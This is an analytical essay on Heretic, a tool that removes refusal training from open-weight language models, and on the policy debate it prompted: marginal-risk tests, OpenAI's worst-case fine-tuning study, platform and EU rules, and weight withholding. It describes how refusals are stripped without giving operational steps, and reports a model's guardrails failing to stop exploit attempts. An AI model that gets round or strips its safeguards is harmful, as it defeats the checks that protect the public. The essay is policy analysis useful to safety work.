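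The lack of evidence does not show that there is widespread hidden harm either. Thirteen million downloads could reflect many curious hobbyists and a few criminals, or more criminal use than anyone has detected. Resolving this would require evidence from seized devices, victims' cases that investigators trace to a particular model, or surveys that ask users what they do with the models, rather than better download counts.

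## What Heretic added to the dispute over open-weight models

People argued about publishing model weights long before Heretic existed, and experts could already remove refusals. Heretic let people without training in the field do the same. After that, refusal training was hard to defend as a lasting safeguard for a published model, and people argued instead about whether losing that safeguard matters and who should respond.

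### Weidmann's case and the replies

Weidmann told NPR that an AI model is a tool for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that people can use it in many ways.

The comparison with web search works well for questions that a web page already answers, but less well when a model writes a program, adapts instructions to someone's circumstances or corrects their mistakes over a long conversation. Search results also contain no encouragement, and encouragement from modified models was Samuel Hunter's main worry. But Hunter described individual examples, which don't show how often models encourage users or whether it changes what people do.

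Weidmann also objected that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which he said created a stifling intellectual climate. This objection is much more persuasive for politics, religion and sex, where reasonable people disagree about what a model should discuss, than for chemical weapons. Heretic is designed to remove refusals in general, without distinguishing between these subjects. It also leaves much of the developer's influence in place, since a political slant learned in training can survive the edit.

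His most ambitious argument, which he made to NPR, was that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their position will become permanent. He returned to the theme in his last public post, on 28 November 2026. According to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal (2026), he warned that people might come to see everything through AI and urged them to decide for themselves how it shapes their view.

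Weidmann was right that developers can have unrestricted models while the public does not. But publishing weights doesn't distribute power evenly, because few people own the hardware to run the largest models. Vivian Voss cites a finding in a 2024 *Nature* paper that companies often use the language of openness in ways that concentrate power in a few large firms. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi accepts that a variety of models could reduce the concentration of power, but notes that openness also suits its corporate backers. Nvidia, for example, benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips.

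Noam Schwartz of Alice was more concerned about who else gains access. He told NPR that everybody can now run a state-of-the-art model and use it for "great things and terrible things". Kawin Ethayarajh told the Financial Times that removing safeguards used to take a more informed and persistent person. That barrier probably stopped some impulsive or isolated people, the group Hunter worries about most, though it would not have stopped a state or a well-funded gang.

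Schwartz and Weidmann largely agreed about the facts. Both thought access had spread widely, and Schwartz accepted that models without guardrails have legitimate uses. He told the Financial Times that "the genie is out of the bottle" and that society needed to prepare.

Engberson's *On Heretic and the Fragile Morality of LLMs* argued that tools like Heretic reveal how brittle safety training is and do not turn safe models into dangerous ones. The model did contain the dangerous knowledge before the edit, but the argument understates the practical change, because that knowledge matters more once an unskilled person can easily extract it.

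### How companies and lawmakers responded

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models organised by NCITE, Hunter's research consortium. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how easily people could get such software on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that people download the models and tools from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. Legislators can regulate well-known companies such as these far more easily than hidden sellers.

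Meta is the only developer known to have taken legal action. In May it sent the Heretic project a legal notice about modified versions of its Llama models, according to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. The project removed those models from every repository it controlled and mocked the notice, pointing out that 168 models from 23 competitors ranked above Llama on a public leaderboard. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* adds that a service provider acting for Meta sent the notice. Both accounts rely on the project's own announcement. No lawsuit appears to have followed.

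The notice applied to the models but not to the program. The project also could not remove Llama versions that other people had published. Other developers may be less able to take such action, because it depends on the terms under which they released a model. Meta's licence sets conditions on the use of Llama, whereas OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone alter and redistribute them.

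The Financial Times published its test on 25 May. In the version The Irish Times carried, Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said Meta assesses its models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. Refusal training alone should not count as a sufficient way to reduce the risk of a model whose weights Meta intends to publish.

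GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It allows source code that people could use to develop malware because such code has educational value and benefits security researchers. These rules fairly clearly permit Heretic, since it edits models and does not itself attack anything.

Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for "harmful purposes", according to the International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most abliterated models don't fit this description, because their makers usually offer them for general use and abliteration teaches them nothing harmful.

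### From removable refusals to withheld weights

If almost anyone can remove a model's refusals, its developer should judge a release by what the model can do without them, and the evidence supports doing so. That evidence alone does not justify withholding the weights, because a model with no dangerous abilities would be harmless even if it never refused. The case for withholding them also depends on the model adding serious harm beyond what people could already do by other means. Researchers call this added harm the marginal risk.

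*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a way to assess the marginal risk of open models. An assessor specifies a threat, establishes how much of it exists without open models and what defences are in place, and then looks for evidence of what open models add. The paper concludes that the research available at the time was not good enough to measure marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

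The marginal risk depends heavily on the alternative used for comparison. Tech Against Terrorism's 2026 pilot compared models with web search, using an AI agent to run equivalent searches and grading how much the models' answers added. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the public could find online. This is evidence against the claim that everything dangerous is already on the internet. But only two of the 27 models had been modified, so at least 13 of the 15 gave such an answer with their refusal training intact.

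Another alternative is an older open-weight model, which people can already modify. Compared with that, a new release adds only the improvement since the last one. Suppose that five successive releases each make an attack 10 per cent more likely to succeed. Every developer could truthfully say its model added little, yet together the five would raise the likelihood by 61 per cent. Every release in a series can therefore pass a test of marginal risk even when the series as a whole is dangerous.

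A third alternative is a closed model, in which case the risk depends on how far open models lag behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Earlier in the year, the Financial Times had reported a historical lag of six to 12 months, and the International AI Safety Report had put it at less than a year. These estimates use different measures, so they don't establish how quickly the gap is closing.

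If open models trail the best public models by only months, the argument that they are too weak to matter becomes less reassuring. But the short gap strengthens another argument for open release, that withholding a particular model achieves less if a comparable open one will soon exist anyway.

The lag is most useful in cybersecurity, where it gives defenders time to act. Security researchers told NPR that companies using closed models to find and patch vulnerabilities may keep an advantage over attackers using open ones. Six months is enough time to fix widely used software, although many organisations install updates late. Chemical and biological weapons have no comparable patch, so a delay there mostly postpones the problem.

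A model can also seem equal to the best ones overall but be much weaker at a particular task. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in July that Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, showed that open-weight models could stand "toe-to-toe" with the best closed ones. That month, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how far models could get through a 32-step cyberattack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

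The two institutes also found that Kimi K3's guardrails did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. Abliteration would add little to a model that already complies. For hacking, at least, the decision to publish such a model depends far more on how capable it is than on how strongly it refuses.

### Testing models without their refusals

A developer can estimate the marginal risk before release by removing the refusals itself. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025). Its researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous areas by training it on biology tasks with web browsing and on hacking challenges in which it could write and run code.

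This was a harder test than abliteration, which removes refusals without adding skills. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study is a good example of marginal-risk reasoning and its weaknesses. OpenAI chose the threshold and evaluated its own product. It could test only the methods available in 2025, but people can combine the published weights with better tools and training data for years afterwards.

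Such tests remain unusual. Tech Against Terrorism wrote in 2026 that it knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published an attempt to strip the model's guardrails. That claim seems too broad, because OpenAI's study comes close to such an attempt, although the study measured what the model could do without refusals, not how well the refusals resisted removal. Google did not specify in its statement to the Financial Times whether its evaluations cover models without refusals.

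An American executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and a classified process for measuring their hacking abilities. Measuring ability is the right approach for open-weight models, because the results still apply after someone removes a model's refusals. But a voluntary review cannot stop a release, and developers still have to decide what result would be bad enough to withhold the weights.

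### Filtering data and limiting downloads

The *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggest that data filtering can still work after someone removes a model's refusals. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, according to the Financial Times. Filtering suits specialised subjects such as biological weapons better than it suits fraud, and it offers no protection against the encouragement that concerned Hunter.

Hosting platforms could remove modified models or the programs that make them. In a May 2026 post, Weidmann wrote that the Heretic Project was "under attack" and listed its weak points. Nearly all Heretic-made models were on Hugging Face. A German site had a copy of the code, but collaboration still depended on GitHub, and only Weidmann could approve changes. He planned to spread the code, the models and the community across more services and countries.

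His list suggests that if one or two American companies had acted at that point, they would have caused real disruption. They would also have made modified models harder for casual users to find, which matters if the main concern is people with little skill or patience. The effect would shrink as copies spread.

Platforms would also have to decide which models to remove. Labels such as "abliterated" make that easy now, but the models' makers could drop them as soon as a ban began. The International AI Safety Report warned that after release it can be hard to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones. A ban on every modified model would affect security researchers as well as criminals.

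### Duties on people who modify or deploy models

Rules can also apply to the people and businesses that use a modified model. In May 2026, the law firm Akerman advised companies to rely mainly on their own controls, rather than a model's training, to safeguard any open-weight model they run. It suggested checking who can alter the weights and whether employees or suppliers use unapproved modified models. These measures can work even when a model no longer refuses requests, because the company controls the computers and can restrict what its staff do with them.

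The same is true of businesses that sell access to modified models. The start-up Abliteration AI, whose service heise online described in September, runs the models for its customers, so it could check who they are, watch for abuse and close accounts. Tech Against Terrorism has called for companies that run models for others to investigate customers who make large-scale use of models whose refusals have been removed. Such duties would restore some of the control that developers of closed models have, but would not affect people who run their own copies at home.

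The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Abliteration falls far short of the threshold. Arditi's team spent less than $5 on computing to edit a model with 70 billion parameters. If training such a model cost $5 million, a modification would have to cost about $1.7 million to reach the threshold, more than 300,000 times what the team spent. Heretic's repeated trials raise the cost of an edit, but not nearly enough to reach that level. Although the threshold makes sense as a measure of how much new training someone has done, it is a poor measure of how much an edit changes a model's safety.

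Someone who modifies a model with Heretic would therefore probably not take on a provider's duties under the guidelines. Other parts of the Act can apply to a business that builds a product on the modified model, depending on the product's purpose. They place few obligations on a hobbyist, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

The Act places more duties on the original developer. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk even if it publishes the weights. An assessment that relied on refusals would ignore the fact that people can remove them, as they already have in thousands of published models. The Commission could address abliteration more effectively by requiring developers to test models with refusals removed than by regulating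 everyone who edits a model.

### Withholding weights when other countries publish them

Withholding weights is the only one of these policies that prevents abliteration of a particular model, because abliteration requires access to the weights. But it denies the model to researchers, companies that need to keep data on their own machines, and defenders such as the Hugging Face staff who turned to an open-weight model after the 2026 break-in. It also can't undo earlier releases.

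Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, rejects the choice between "open" and "closed" as too crude. It also warns that existing rules are not equipped for models that nobody can withdraw after release. A developer could give vetted researchers access first, or delay publication while defenders use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities. The delay would be most valuable for a model that leads the field in a dangerous ability, because attackers would have no equivalent to use in the meantime.

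Akerman expected policymakers in the United States, the EU and Britain to reconsider whether open-weight models should face distribution controls as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Much of the political pressure is against such controls. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe that governments from Brussels to Beijing are promoting open AI and that Washington sees strategic value in it. The three writers favour technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation by society. In July 2026, according to Willison, almost every big name in AI signed public letters about open weights and American leadership.

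National rules also have limited reach because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's calculation, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States had stopped its own companies from publishing weights, people could still have downloaded the strongest open-weight model.

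In a report on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the chairs called this a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted the United States to build up its own open models.

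These proposals could make American institutions less dependent on Chinese developers, but they would do little about modified models. Rules for federal contractors would not apply to people who run modified models at home, and stronger American open models would give people more to modify. The United States and China would both have to agree to any limit on the most dangerous releases, and each would have to give up some of the influence it hopes to gain by publishing models.
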